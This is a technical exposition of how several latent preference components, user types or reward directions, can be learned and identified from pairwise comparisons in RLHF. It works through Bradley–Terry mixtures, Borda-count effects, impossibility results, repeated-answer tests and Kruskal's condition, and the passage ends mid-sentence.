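# Learning several latent preference components from binary comparisons, and whether the components can be identified

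## What is learned, and from what data

Preference learning estimates what people want from the choices they make. In work on large language models, a person usually sees a prompt and two responses and picks one. Developers train a reward model, a function that scores each response, on many such comparisons, then train the language model to write responses that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its standard form assumes that a single score for each response works for everyone. But people disagree about what makes a response good, and one person may care about several things at once, while the data often record only which response the person picked. The research described here tries to recover the hidden components of such data, whether kinds of user or separate concerns, from the choices alone.

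### One comparison, one reward

A single comparison records which answer a person preferred, but not why. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) takes its running example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the answers of many models. The prompt asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa, and adds that political positions can change and that the latest sources are worth checking. The person preferred the second answer, perhaps because it was correct, because it was longer, or because of the caution at the end.

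The usual bridge from choices to scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace back to Zermelo in 1929 and to Bradley and Terry in 1952. Write x for the prompt, y for a response and r(x,y) for its reward. The probability that a person picks A over B is then

σ(r(x,A) − r(x,B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95.

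The standard method computes the reward from the language model's own representation of text. The model turns a prompt x and response y into a vector, the embedding φ(x,y), which is often its internal state at the last token. Liu and colleagues list 768 dimensions for the smallest GPT-2 and 4,096 for LLaMA 7B. The reward is a weighted sum of the embedding's entries, w·φ(x,y). Since the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, the probability of the observed choice is σ(w·Δ), where Δ is the chosen response's embedding minus the rejected one's. Fitting w means maximising the sum of log σ(w·Δ) over all comparisons, which is ordinary logistic regression.

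Suppose embeddings had just two coordinates, the first rising with detail and the second with brevity. (Real coordinates have no such labels.) Response A is at (3, 1), response B is at (1, 2), and w is (1, 0.5), so the rewards are 3.5 and 2. If the person chooses A, Δ is (2, −1), w·Δ is 1.5, and the model gave that choice a probability of 0.82. Adding 10 to both rewards would not change this probability, so comparisons can determine rewards only up to a constant. More generally, Liu and colleagues point out that the data carry information only about the directions of w that alter reward differences.

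### Where one reward is not enough

In a hypothetical example, one prompt has a short, a medium and a long answer. For 70% of users, each step up in length adds 2 to the reward, and for the other 30% it subtracts 2. The share who prefer medium to short is 0.7·σ(2) + 0.3·σ(−2), about 65%, and the share who prefer long to medium is the same. A single Bradley–Terry reward that matches both figures must rise by about 0.63 per step, or 1.26 from short to long, so it predicts that 78% of users prefer long to short. The true share is 69%. More data cannot remove this error, because no single set of rewards for the three answers reproduces all three percentages.

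A single reward fitted to comparisons from several groups is a compromise between their preferences. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) proves that Bradley–Terry learning finds the member of the Bradley–Terry family closest to the real choice probabilities in Kullback–Leibler divergence. When the data mix several groups, those probabilities are an average of the groups' probabilities, weighted by how often each group answers. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) derived a lower bound on the distance between the shared reward and a group's own. The bound grows as the group gets smaller and as its preferences get more distinctive. In their experiment with film reviews, the majority cared about positive sentiment and the minority about conciseness. The language model they trained on one reward wrote very positive text and ignored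 conciseness. At the level of individuals, *PEBS* (2026) describes the pooled reward model as a fit to an average rater who corresponds to no actual annotator.

*MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gives a theorem to the same effect. If each of K groups accounts for at least a share ρ of the answers on every prompt, the loss of any single-reward model, however rich its reward function, is at least 2ρK times the variance across groups of their average choice probabilities, plus an entropy term. The averages are over pairs of responses. If both responses come independently from the same model in random order, every group's average is exactly one half by symmetry, so the variance is zero and only the entropy term remains. The theorem therefore adds to the entropy term only when the order of the pair carries information, which the three-answer example does not require.

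A single user with several concerns often poses no problem for the Bradley–Terry model. Someone who always gives detail twice the weight of brevity has one reward vector, and the model can describe them exactly. Problems arise when the weights shift from one comparison to the next. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, point to cycles, in which a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A because a different attribute dominates each comparison. No reward function can represent such a cycle. Splitting a consistent user's reward into concerns is still useful, because other users may have the same concerns but weigh them differently.

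### User types and reward directions

A component, in what follows, is any latent part of the preference data, and it comes in two kinds. A user type is a class of users who share one reward function. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026), for instance, assumes a population of "human types", each with its own linear reward. If type k makes up a share πₖ of the population and has reward vector wₖ, the likelihood of a set of comparisons from unknown users is

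∏ᵢ Σₖ πₖ σ(wₖ·Δᵢ).

This is a mixture model. It sums over types because the type that produced comparison i is unknown, and it weights each type's probability by its share. Shen and colleagues also let the shares vary with the prompt.

A reward direction is a vector in embedding space that scores responses, and several of them together form a basis. Here users do not fall into classes. Each user u has a short list of user weights aᵤ, which say how much each direction counts for that user. With the directions as the columns of a matrix V, the user's reward vector is V·aᵤ, and the likelihood is

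∏ᵤ ∏ᵢ σ(Δᵤᵢ·V·aᵤ).

This is a factor model. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) takes it from collaborative ranking, which uses a few answers from each of many people to estimate everyone's preferences. In *LoRe*, each user's weights must be non-negative and sum to one. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) allows negative weights, so one user can penalise what another rewards.

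The factor model adds up rewards and then applies the logistic function, whereas the mixture applies the logistic function to each user type's reward and then averages the probabilities. Suppose the directions are (2, 0), which scores detail, and (0, 1), which scores brevity. A user who gives each a weight of 0.5 has the reward vector (1, 0.5) and picks A over B with probability 0.82, as before. If instead half the users belong to a type with reward vector (2, 0) and half to a type with (0, 1), the detail type picks A with probability 0.98 and the brevity type with probability 0.27, so A wins 63% of the time overall. Each user type corresponds to a user who puts all their weight on one direction, and the factor model can also represent users who divide their weight between directions.

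### Comparisons without attribute labels

A more direct way to learn about separate concerns is to ask annotators to rate them. In the HelpSteer2 dataset, each response has ratings on several named dimensions. Reward models such as ArmoRM learn to predict such ratings for a fixed set of attributes, then learn from comparisons how to weight them. Their components therefore have names before training begins. Methods presented as working "without extra annotation" don't use these ratings, so they have to find the components first and then try to name them.

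The main reason to do without ratings on separate criteria is that they cost far more to collect from people than comparisons between two responses. Shen and colleagues add that existing datasets cover only a few attributes, chosen in advance. Developers can have a language model supply the ratings, but Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, warn that such labels can introduce biases.

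Luo and colleagues exclude the model's ratings of attributes but keep its choices between responses. Their roughly 550,000 comparisons combine human choices from HH-RLHF with choices made by a GPT model in UltraFeedback. Shen and colleagues built one of their training sets from HelpSteer2 itself. For each attribute, they labeled the higher-rated response as chosen, then dropped the pairs on which all attributes agreed and mixed the rest into a set of 23,500 comparisons. The conflicts in that set are between attributes, and the filter makes them more frequent, so a method that separates the components there has not yet separated kinds of people.

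It matters a great deal whether the data include user identifiers, which are different from attribute labels. In pooled comparisons, such as those collected by Luo and colleagues, each record holds a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one, and nothing connects two answers by the same person. Linked comparisons show which answers came from the same user, who can remain anonymous. PRISM, with 1,500 participants from 75 countries, has linked comparisons, as does Community Alignment, a larger survey of the same sort. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) describes the underlying process as drawing a user, who then makes a choice; pooled data record the choice but not which user was drawn.

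With linked comparisons the mixture likelihood changes to

∏ᵤ Σₖ πₖ ∏ᵢ σ(wₖ·Δᵤᵢ).

The sum over types is now outside the product over one user's comparisons, so a single type has to account for all of that user's answers. The factor model always needs links between a user's comparisons, because it has a separate aᵤ for each user. Methods that look for reward directions in pooled data, such as the Decomposed Reward Models of Luo and colleagues, can't use that likelihood and need another criterion.

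### Determined, found, understood

The claim that a dataset contains four preference components can mean that the data determine these four and no others (identifiability), that an optimiser produced these four from this sample (estimation), or that a person can recognise what the four represent (interpretation). Establishing one of these is poor evidence for the others.

Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, treat identifiability as the question of whether exact knowledge of the distribution of the observations would determine the parameters. Sample size therefore plays no role. A model is strictly identifiable if two different parameter settings always produce two different distributions. No mixture meets this definition literally, because swapping the labels of types 1 and 2 does not change the distribution.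 K types can be numbered in K! ways. This ambiguity is harmless in maximum likelihood fitting but can cause problems for Bayesian methods. Allman and colleagues count a model as strictly identifiable if renumbering is the only ambiguity.

A weaker property, generic identifiability, is usually enough in practice. A model is generically identifiable if uniqueness fails only on a set of parameter values of measure zero, meaning that a random draw from the parameter space has zero probability of landing in that set. For example, uniqueness fails when two user types have exactly the same reward vector, because shares of 30% and 70% then give the same distribution as shares of 60% and 40%. Even the slightest difference between the vectors removes this particular ambiguity.

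The factor model, with no restriction on the weights, fails even the weaker test. For any invertible matrix R, replacing V by V·R and each aᵤ by R⁻¹·aᵤ leaves every product V·aᵤ unchanged. In the example, the directions (2, 0) and (0, 1) can be replaced by (2, 1) and (2, −1). The user who had weights (0.5, 0.5) then has weights (0.5, 0). Their reward vector is still (1, 0.5) and every prediction is the same, but a user who seemed to balance two concerns now seems to have only one. This can happen at every parameter value, not just on a negligible set. Eldagla and colleagues conclude that the data can identify the space the directions span and the users' reward functions, but not the individual directions.

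Disagreement can be ambiguous in the same way. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, consider a pair of responses on which anonymous users split evenly. Every user may be choosing at random, users may form two equal camps that are each certain of their choice, or everyone may think the responses are tied but have to pick one because the interface requires it. All three cases produce the same pooled data, so collecting more of it doesn't distinguish them. However, their analysis treats each pair of responses separately. A model that connects different pairs through their embeddings can use more information, provided that the connection it assumes is correct.

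Estimation can fail even when a model is identifiable, so a failed fit does not show that the components were absent from the data. If one item in a Bradley–Terry model wins every comparison it enters, the likelihood keeps rising as its reward grows, and no finite reward maximises it. Penalising large rewards fixes this. Mixtures are harder to fit because their log-likelihood can have several peaks, and Fang and colleagues describe the fitting methods as mostly empirical for that reason. Restarting the optimiser from different points can reveal other solutions, but Allman and colleagues note that this check relies on knowing that the number of solutions is finite.

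A mixture model can recover the components correctly and still leave their interpretation open. Liu and colleagues describe a common model in which annotators share one reward and differ only in reliability. The choice probability is σ(β·w·Δ), with a larger β for more consistent annotators. When the reward difference w·Δ is 1.5, an annotator with β = 2 picks the better response 95% of the time, and one with β = 0.5 picks it 68% of the time. A mixture model fitted to these annotators' choices could correctly recover two user types, with reward vectors 2w and 0.5w. Both types rank every pair of responses the same way, so it would be wrong to describe them as two sets of values.

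## What comparisons from unidentified users can reveal

Pooled comparisons of two responses reveal only the share of users who prefer one to the other. More data makes the estimate of that share more precise but adds nothing else about the pair. Any conclusion about hidden components must therefore rest on these shares and on assumptions about how different pairs are related.

### How a single reward ranks responses

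Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when users disagree, a single reward fitted to their choices ranks responses by Borda count, a score from voting theory. A response's Borda count is the probability that a random user prefers it to a randomly chosen rival. The theorem assumes unlimited data, a finite set of responses in which all pairs appear equally often, and a reward that can take any value at each response.

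The result follows from the equations for the best fit. At the maximum of the likelihood, every response a satisfies

Σ_b σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ_b P(a beats b),

where b runs over all the responses and a against itself counts as one half. The left side is the number of wins that the fitted reward predicts for a, and the right side is the number it actually gets. Predicted wins go up with r(a), so the response with more actual wins must have the higher reward.

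Suppose 60% of users rank three responses A, B, C, the other 40% rank them B, C, A, and everyone always chooses the response they rank higher. A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and 60% with C. B wins only 40% against A but 100% against C, so its average is 70%, and the fitted reward puts B first even though most users prefer A. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known weaknesses that RLHF inherits from the Borda count, under which an option can lose even if it beats every other option head to head.

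The order also depends on which other responses appear in the data and how often. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, extended the theorem to uneven sampling and gave an example with two equally common user types. One type assigns three responses the rewards 6, 1 and 4, and the other assigns them 3, 9 and 4. The first two responses appear equally often. If the third makes up 2% of the sample, the fitted reward ranks the second response highest. At 4% it ranks the first response highest, although no user's preferences have changed. They also estimated rewards for groups with different political leanings from Pew Research Center surveys. Sampling the answer options unevenly could change the ranking for 306 of 1,519 questions, and the top option for 136.

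A reward of the form w·φ(x,y) can't be set independently for each response, so it may not follow the Borda order exactly. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of mixing criteria with HH-RLHF, where annotators judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness, and the reward model's input doesn't include the criterion. They compared reward models on pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to extract harmful content. The model trained on harmlessness alone scored the harmful answer higher in 3.7% of pairs, the one trained on helpfulness alone in 52.4%, and the one trained on both in 25.1%.

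Pooled data can at least show that a single reward fits the data badly. In the same experiment, Siththaranjan and colleagues fitted a mean and a variance to each response's reward instead of a single value, then calculated the share of total variation due to differences between the means. The share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined. They already knew that the combined data had two criteria. Without that knowledge, a low share could equally come from two groups of users or from less consistent annotators.

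### Why the average reward is out of reach

The Borda count reflects how strongly people feel only through how consistently they choose. An alternative is to rank responses by the average of all users' rewards, and Shirali and colleagues give a further reason to do so. Comparisons determine each type's reward only up to a constant, so a sensible way of combining rewards should give the same ranking when those constants change. Under mild conditions, only weighted sums do. Ranking responses by the reward of the worst-off type, for example, does not, because adding a constant to one type's rewards can change which type is worst off.

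But pooled comparisons don't determine the average reward. In another of their examples, 90% of users prefer response 2 to response 1 by 0.5, and the remaining 10% find response 2 offensive and prefer response 1 by 10.5. The average reward is 0.6 higher for response 1, but users pick response 2 in 56% of comparisons. If every user instead preferred response 2 by 0.24, they would also pick it 56% of the time, and the average reward would be higher for response 2. No number of comparisons between these two responses can distinguish the two populations.

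Shirali and colleagues generalize this into an impossibility result (Proposition 5.1). They call the ranking by average reward learnable if some algorithm can get it right more often than chance, by a fixed margin, from a number of comparisons that depends only on the average rewards. The algorithm must succeed whatever the individual rewards are. They prove that no algorithm can do this when there are at least two responses and two user types, for any model in which choice probabilities vary continuously with rewards.

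The paper's simplest proof keeps the average preference fixed while concentrating it in fewer users. If everyone prefers A to B by 1, A wins 73% of comparisons. If 10% of users prefer A by 10 and the rest are indifferent, the average is still 1, but A wins only 55%. If 1% prefer A by 100, it wins 50.5%. As the share of users with a preference shrinks, the data approach fair coin flips. The same happens for a population that prefers B by 1 on average. An algorithm that picked the option with the higher average more than half the time would therefore, given coin flips, have to answer A more than half the time and also B more than half the time, which is impossible.

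An earlier theorem by Siththaranjan and colleagues covers users who always choose the response they prefer. Such choices do not show how strong a preference is, so the average cannot be recovered from them. Under the Bradley–Terry model, one user's inconsistency does indicate strength. For example, someone who picks A 73% of the time has a reward difference of 1. Pooling users' choices loses this information, because a 73% share may come from one person's inconsistency or from disagreement between people.

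A more modest goal is to correct the error that comes from treating a mixed population as one user. When disagreements are small, the main error depends on the variance of the reward difference across users, so an estimate of that variance would allow a correction. Shirali and colleagues also prove that no estimator that minimises a sum of losses over pooled comparisons can estimate this variance consistently. Most practical methods use estimators of this kind.

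The proof of Proposition 5.1 relies on fewer and fewer people having stronger and stronger preferences, and a developer might reasonably assume that this doesn't happen. In a milder case, the pooled reward did fairly well. Shirali and colleagues relabelled HH-RLHF with three artificial user types, who preferred long, short and medium-length texts, and trained a reward model based on Llama 3 8B. Its ranking agreed with the true average reward on 89.6% of test pairs. Training on labels that all three types had agreed on raised this to 93.9%. The impossibility result means that agreement with the true average isn't guaranteed, and that the pooled data alone can't show when it fails.

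### What one question leaves open

Random choice, opposed camps and forced answers can all produce an even split, and Saravanan and colleagues work out the full range of explanations for any split. They describe the answers to one question with three numbers:

- μ is the share of users who choose A minus the share who choose B.
- α is the share of answers in which the user had no preference and had to pick anyway.
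- τ measures lasting disagreement between people. It is the variance across users of each user's average answer, where a preference for A counts as 1, a preference for B as −1 and no preference as 0.

Their theorem states that pooled answers determine μ, and that α and τ can then be any non-negative numbers with

α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

If A wins 70% of comparisons, μ is 0.4. Between none and 60% of the answers may then come from people without a preference. Three populations that produce this split are:

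| Population | α | τ |
|---|---|---|
| Every user prefers A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time | 0 | 0 |
| 70% of users always prefer A and 30% always prefer B | 0 | 0.84 |
| 40% of users always prefer A and 60% have no preference | 0.6 | 0.24 |

A developer might want to treat these populations differently, for instance by personalising responses for the second and accepting either response from the third. But Saravanan and colleagues show that no test on pooled answers can tell such populations apart more reliably than guessing. The theorem also assumes that people without a preference are equally likely to choose either response. If they tend to pick the longer response or the one on the left, for example, even μ no longer measures what users prefer.

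Because the theorem treats each question separately, asking more questions helps only if a model connects the answers.

### Counting equations for a fixed set of responses

A mixture of Bradley–Terry models supplies a connection. Each user type has one reward for each response, and that reward has to account for every comparison in which the response appears. With n responses and K types, the probability that response i beats response j is

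P(i beats j) = Σₖ πₖ σ(rₖᵢ − rₖⱼ).

Only differences in reward matter, so each type has n − 1 free rewards. The shares sum to one, so K − 1 of them are free. That makes Kn − 1 unknowns in total. Each pair of responses contributes one equation, which gives n(n − 1)/2 equations.

| User types | Responses | Unknowns | Equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| 2 | 5 | 9 | 10 |
| 3 | 6 | 17 | 15 |
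| 3 | 7 | 20 | 21 |
| 4 | 8 | 31 | 28 |
| 4 | 9 | 35 | 36 |

Identifying K types generally requires at least 2K + 1 responses. With two types and four responses, the rewards and shares can usually vary gradually without changing any of the six pairwise percentages, so even knowing those percentages exactly does not determine the types.

Having enough equations does not guarantee a unique solution. The equation x² = 4 has one unknown but two solutions, and in a larger system some equations may follow from the others. For two types, the question remained open until *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proved that both types' rewards and shares are generically identifiable with five or more responses.

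Their proof replaces each reward r with a strength a = eʳ, so that response i beats response j with probability aᵢ/(aᵢ + aⱼ) within a type. Multiplying out the denominators turns the equations into polynomial equations. This system always has at least two solutions, the true parameters and the same parameters with the types swapped. Zhang and colleagues use algebraic geometry to show that if a polynomial system has at least two solutions for almost all parameter values, and exactly two at a single value that avoids certain degenerate cases, then it has exactly two for almost all values. They therefore need to check only one suitable example to rule out other solutions for almost all parameter values.

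A check of one example with the computer algebra system Magma settles the case of five responses. The example has strengths (1, 2, 3, 4, 5) for one type and (1, 8, 9, 3, 2) for the other, with a 30% share for the first type. Magma confirmed that there were exactly two solutions. The result extends to larger sets by adding one response at a time. Once the shares and the strengths of the first n − 1 responses are known, the comparisons with the new response reduce to linear equations for its two strengths, which almost always have a single solution.

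*Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (Zhao and Xia, 2019) shows, however, that two types are not strictly identifiable from pairwise comparisons, no matter how many responses there are. In its counterexample, each type regards all the responses except one as equally good. Comparisons among those equally good responses are then 50/50, and the exceptional response beats each of them with the same probability, so that probability is all the data can determine. If it is 70%, there may be two equally large types who pick the exceptional response 90% and 50% of the time, or two equally large types who pick it 80% and 60% of the time.

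Such populations have only three free parameters, the two types' reward gaps and the share, whereas the general model with five responses has nine. They therefore make up a set of measure zero, so the counterexample doesn't conflict with the theorem. But real data can come close to the counterexample, for instance when a prompt has one correct answer and four that are wrong in much the same way. The types might still be identifiable then, but only through small differences between the four wrong answers, which would take a great many comparisons to measure.

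The need for many comparisons also explains how two types can be identifiable when the average reward is not learnable. Zhang and colleagues assume the percentages are known exactly, while Shirali and colleagues require a sample size that depends only on the average rewards. As strong preferences are concentrated in fewer users, the percentages approach 50%. The types may be identifiable in principle at every step, but the number of comparisons needed to find them grows without limit.

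The theory is less complete for three or more types. Zhao and Xia's counterexample extends to any number of types, so strict identifiability fails however many there are. Zhang and colleagues note that their method could in principle establish generic identifiability for more than two types, but they leave this to future work. Seven responses are necessary for three types, but the equation count does not show that they are sufficient.

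Much stronger results hold when each user ranks all the responses, because all the comparisons in a ranking come from one person. The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to rankings by having the user pick the best response, then the best of the rest, and so on. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (2016) proves that under this model, rankings of four responses always identify two distinct types. With eight responses, up to six types are generically identifiable, according to a result that Zhao and Xia cite, while the equation count for pooled pairs allows at most three.

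### When every prompt is different

The result for five responses requires data on all ten pairs among the same five responses to one prompt. Each record in HH-RLHF contains a conversation and only one pair of candidate replies. That pair gives one equation, but two types with unrestricted rewards add two unknowns, the reward difference for each type. Adding prompts therefore widens the gap between the number of unknowns and the number of equations. Learning anything about types from such data requires assuming that the same reward function applies across prompts, usually a weighted sum of embedding coordinates.

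If each user has a reward vector w, the probability of choosing the first response is the average of σ(w·Δ) over users, where Δ is here the first response's embedding minus the second's. The logistic function can be written as σ(t) = ½ + ½ tanh(t/2), which gives

P(Δ) = ½ + ½ E[tanh(w·Δ/2)].

Because tanh(−t) = −tanh(t), users with reward vector −w cancel an equal number of users with reward vector w. If 70% of users have w and 30% have −w, their tanh terms average to 0.4·tanh(w·Δ/2). The average is the same if 40% have w and 60% choose by coin flip. Both populations produce the same percentages for every pair of responses, so more comparisons or more varied prompts cannot distinguish them.

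The earlier example about length works this way, with 70% of users preferring longer answers and 30% preferring shorter ones equally strongly. The percentages would be the same if 40% of users preferred longer answers just as strongly and the other 60% chose at random. A developer can't tell from these data whether 30% of users prefer shorter answers or none do.

The 60% could also consist of two equal camps with reward vectors v and −v, for any v. The camps might disagree about politeness or about politics, but their choices cancel on every pair, so the pooled comparisons don't show which. More generally, pooled comparisons can't show the preferences of any part of the population that is symmetric around zero. If the whole population is symmetric, each option in every pair is chosen half the time, however strongly individual users feel.

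The cancellation depends on the absence of a constant term. Suppose that appearing first adds 1 to a response's reward for all users, including those with no preference. When w·Δ is 2, the population split 70/30 between w and −w picks the first response 75% of the time, and the population with 60% coin-flippers picks it 82% of the time. A shared bias could therefore reveal opposed groups, provided that the data record the order of the responses and the bias is the same for everyone.

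### Identifiability without exact opposites

If no two types are exact opposites, the mixture over embeddings is identifiable for any finite number of types. Suppose that the reward vectors are distinct and non-zero, that no vector is the negative of another, and that P(Δ) is known throughout some open region of embedding space. Because tanh is an analytic function, its values in that region fix P(Δ) everywhere. If two such mixtures gave the same P(Δ), subtracting one from the other would give

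Σₖ cₖ tanh(vₖ·Δ/2) = 0 for all Δ,

where the list of vectors vₖ includes each vector from either mixture once, and counts a vector and its negative as the same. A vector found in both mixtures has the difference of its two shares as its coefficient cₖ. A vector found in only one has its share there, with a plus or minus sign. If a vector is in one mixture and its negative is in the other, the coefficient is the sum of the two shares. The mixtures are therefore the same if, and only if, all the coefficients are zero.

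To see that the coefficients cₖ must all be zero, choose a direction d for which the numbers vₖ·d have distinct, non-zero absolute values. Wherever vₖ·d is negative, reverse the signs of both vₖ and cₖ. Now set Δ = s·d and let s grow. Each tanh term approaches 1, and its distance from 1 shrinks like 2e^(−s·vₖ·d). This distance shrinks most slowly for the vector with the smallest vₖ·d. No other term shrinks at that rate, so nothing can cancel it and its coefficient must be zero. Removing that term and repeating the argument shows that the other coefficients are zero too.

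This conclusion is stronger than the one for a fixed set of responses, which covers only two types, but it needs stronger assumptions. The reward must be exactly linear in the embedding, the shares of the types must not vary with the prompt, and the embedding differences must cover an open region. If these differences all lie in a smaller subspace, the data determine only the part of each reward vector within that subspace. Two types can then be opposites within the subspace and differ in other ways outside it.

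The argument also requires the choice probabilities to be exactly logistic. Suppose all users share one reward vector but click at random in 10% of comparisons. The pooled probability is 0.9·σ(w·Δ) + 0.05, which is also the probability for a mixture of 90% attentive users and 10% who always click at random. A fitted model might therefore include a second user type even though all the users are of one type.

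### Why the types are hard to estimate

Even when all the assumptions hold, most comparisons contain little information about types. For small reward differences, tanh(t/2) is close to t/2, so P(Δ) is close to ½ + ¼E[w]·Δ. Populations with the same average reward vector then make nearly the same choices overall. If every user prefers one response by 0.5, they choose it 62.2% of the time. If half the users are indifferent and half prefer it by 1, they choose it 61.6% of the time. With differences four times as large, the two populations choose it 88% and 74% of the time. Only pairs that some users feel strongly about help distinguish the types, because the logistic function is nearly linear for small differences.

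Two nearly opposite types of user are also hard to distinguish from one type mixed with users who choose at random. Suppose that, for one pair of responses, 70% of users have a reward difference of 2 and the other 30% have −1.8, rather than the exactly opposite −2. The first response wins 65.9% of comparisons. If 40% of users had a difference of 2 and the rest chose at random, it would win 65.2%. The gap between these figures would reach twice its standard error only after roughly 20,000 comparisons of this pair. If the minority's difference were −1.9, half as far from exact opposition, the gap would be about half as large and the required number of comparisons about four times as large.

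In practice the task is even harder, because a fitting algorithm can adjust the alternative explanation. It can match the 65.9% exactly on this pair by giving the 60% a faint preference instead of having them choose at random. Only other pairs with large reward differences could then distinguish the two explanations. An optimiser may therefore find two very different sets of user types with almost the same likelihood, one with a sizeable minority who want the opposite of the majority and one with a large group who barely care.

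## What several comparisons from the same user add

Two equal groups of users with opposite preferences give the same pooled comparisons as users who all choose by coin flip, but asking each user the same question twice distinguishes the two cases. Suppose half the users have a reward difference of +2 between responses A and B, and the other half have −2. Each user picks the response they prefer 88% of the time, so their two answers match with probability 0.88² + 0.12², or 79%. If users choose by coin flip, their two answers match 50% of the time.

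The same test works for the earlier example about length. If 70% of users prefer the longer answer by 2 and 30% prefer the shorter one by 2, a user's repeated choices match 79% of the time. If 40% prefer the longer answer by 2 and 60% choose at random, they match only 62% of the time. Repeated choices can therefore show whether any users prefer shorter answers.

### Disagreement between users and within a user

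Saravanan and colleagues turn this test into an exact identity. With μ for A's lead over B and τ for lasting disagreement, as before, two answers from different users differ with probability ½(1 − μ²). Two answers from the same user differ with probability ½(1 − μ² − τ), because a user's lasting preference makes both answers lean the same way. Subtracting one from the other gives

disagreement between users − disagreement within a user = τ/2.

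With the two equal camps, different users disagree 50% of the time and a user disagrees with themselves 21% of the time. The gap is 29 points, so τ is 0.58. In the earlier table, all three populations choose A 70% of the time, and different users disagree 42% of the time in each. But the same user gives two different answers 42% of the time if everyone shares the same inconsistent preference, 30% if 40% of users always prefer A and the rest have no preference, and never if there are two fixed camps.

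Repeated questions do not reveal α, the share of answers given without a preference. Suppose every user prefers A on 40% of occasions and, having no preference, picks at random on the other 60%. They choose A 70% of the time and give different answers to the same question asked twice 42% of the time, just like users who prefer A on 70% of occasions and B on 30%. A "no preference" button separates these cases, since the share of users who press it is α. The button alone does not reveal τ, because it does not show whether the same people keep choosing A. Saravanan and colleagues prove that repeated questions and the option to abstain together determine all three quantities.

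The identity assumes that a user's two answers are independent once their preferences are fixed, which fails if users remember their first answer. Suppose users who choose at random repeat their first answer from memory half the time and choose at random again otherwise. Their answers then match 75% of the time, and τ appears to be 0.5. A user who always clicks on the left also looks perfectly consistent, unless the responses switch sides the second time.

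Measuring τ separately for each question takes a lot of data. Saravanan and colleagues consider a developer who asks for more information when α is above its threshold, personalises when only τ is above its threshold, and otherwise treats disagreement as noise. Their bound gives a number of answers sufficient to make the right decision on every question at once. With 100 questions, a 5% chance of any error, and every α and τ at least 0.1 from its threshold, the bound for each question is about 30,000 repeated pairs, 120,000 single answers, and 1,900 answers with abstention allowed. The bound is conservative. A normal approximation suggests that roughly 1,000 repeated pairs per question would be enough when single answers are plentiful, which is still 100,000 pairs in total.

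Pooling across questions needs much less data. With 1,000 pairs of answers from the same user and 1,000 from different users, spread over the same mix of questions, the standard error of the average τ is at most about 0.045. The average can show that lasting disagreement exists, but not which questions cause it.

### Why two answers do not determine the types

Two answers per user can show how much users disagree without showing what groups they form. In one population, half the users pick A 80% of the time and the other half pick it 20% of the time. In another, 36% of users pick A 90% of the time and the remaining 64% pick it 27.5% of the time. In both, A wins half of all comparisons and 34% of users pick it twice in a row. Both populations therefore have the same τ, and two answers per user cannot distinguish them, however many users answer.

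A third answer from each user can distinguish the two populations. In the first, 24% of users pick A exactly twice out of three, compared with 19% in the second. A few hundred users would be enough to reveal this difference.

The same limit applies when users answer different questions instead of repeating one. Suppose everyone answers the same m two-option questions, and each user's answers are independent given their type. With k types, there are km answer probabilities and k − 1 free shares, for a total of km + k − 1 unknowns. The probabilities of the 2^m possible answer patterns sum to one, which leaves 2^m − 1 equations. For two types, two questions give 3 equations for 5 unknowns, and three questions give 7 equations for 7 unknowns.

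### Kruskal's condition

A theorem of Joseph Kruskal shows when three questions are enough. For each question, make a matrix with one row per type, listing the probability of each possible answer. The matrix's Kruskal rank is the largest number I such that every set of I rows is linearly independent. As Allman and colleagues state the result, the types and their shares are identifiable if all shares are positive and the three Kruskal ranks satisfy

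I₁ + I₂ + I₃ ≥ 2k + 2.

With two types and two possible answers, each question's matrix has rows (p, 1 − p) and (q, 1 − q). If p and q differ, the rows are linearly independent and the matrix has Kruskal rank 2. Three such questions reach the required total of 6. If both types answer one of the three with the same probabilities, its rank falls to 1 and the condition fails.

A small example shows how the third question helps. Take the two equal camps who pick A 80% and 20% of the time, and suppose they do so on all three questions. Split users by their answer to the third question, and tabulate their answers to the other two, with rows for the first question and columns for the second:

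| | A on question 3: second answer A | A on question 3: second answer B | B on question 3: second answer A | B on question 3: second answer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer A | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| First answer B | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.26 |

Let T_A be the left-hand 2×2 table and T_B the right-hand one. Both combine the same answer probabilities for questions 1 and 2, and differ only in how much each type contributes. Multiplying T_A by the inverse of T_B therefore cancels the question 2 probabilities and gives a matrix with rows (4.25, −1) and (1, 0). Its eigenvalues are 4 and 0.25, which are the two types' odds of choosing A on question 3. Its eigenvectors are proportional to (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), the types' answer probabilities on question 1. Without the split on question 3, there is only one table, and many different pairs of types can produce it.

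For more types, Allman and colleagues combine several questions into one. A block of b questions has 2^b possible answer patterns, and for almost all parameter values its Kruskal rank is the smaller of k and 2^b. For four types, blocks of two, two and one questions have ranks 4, 4 and 2, which add up to the required 10. In general, k types are generically identifiable from

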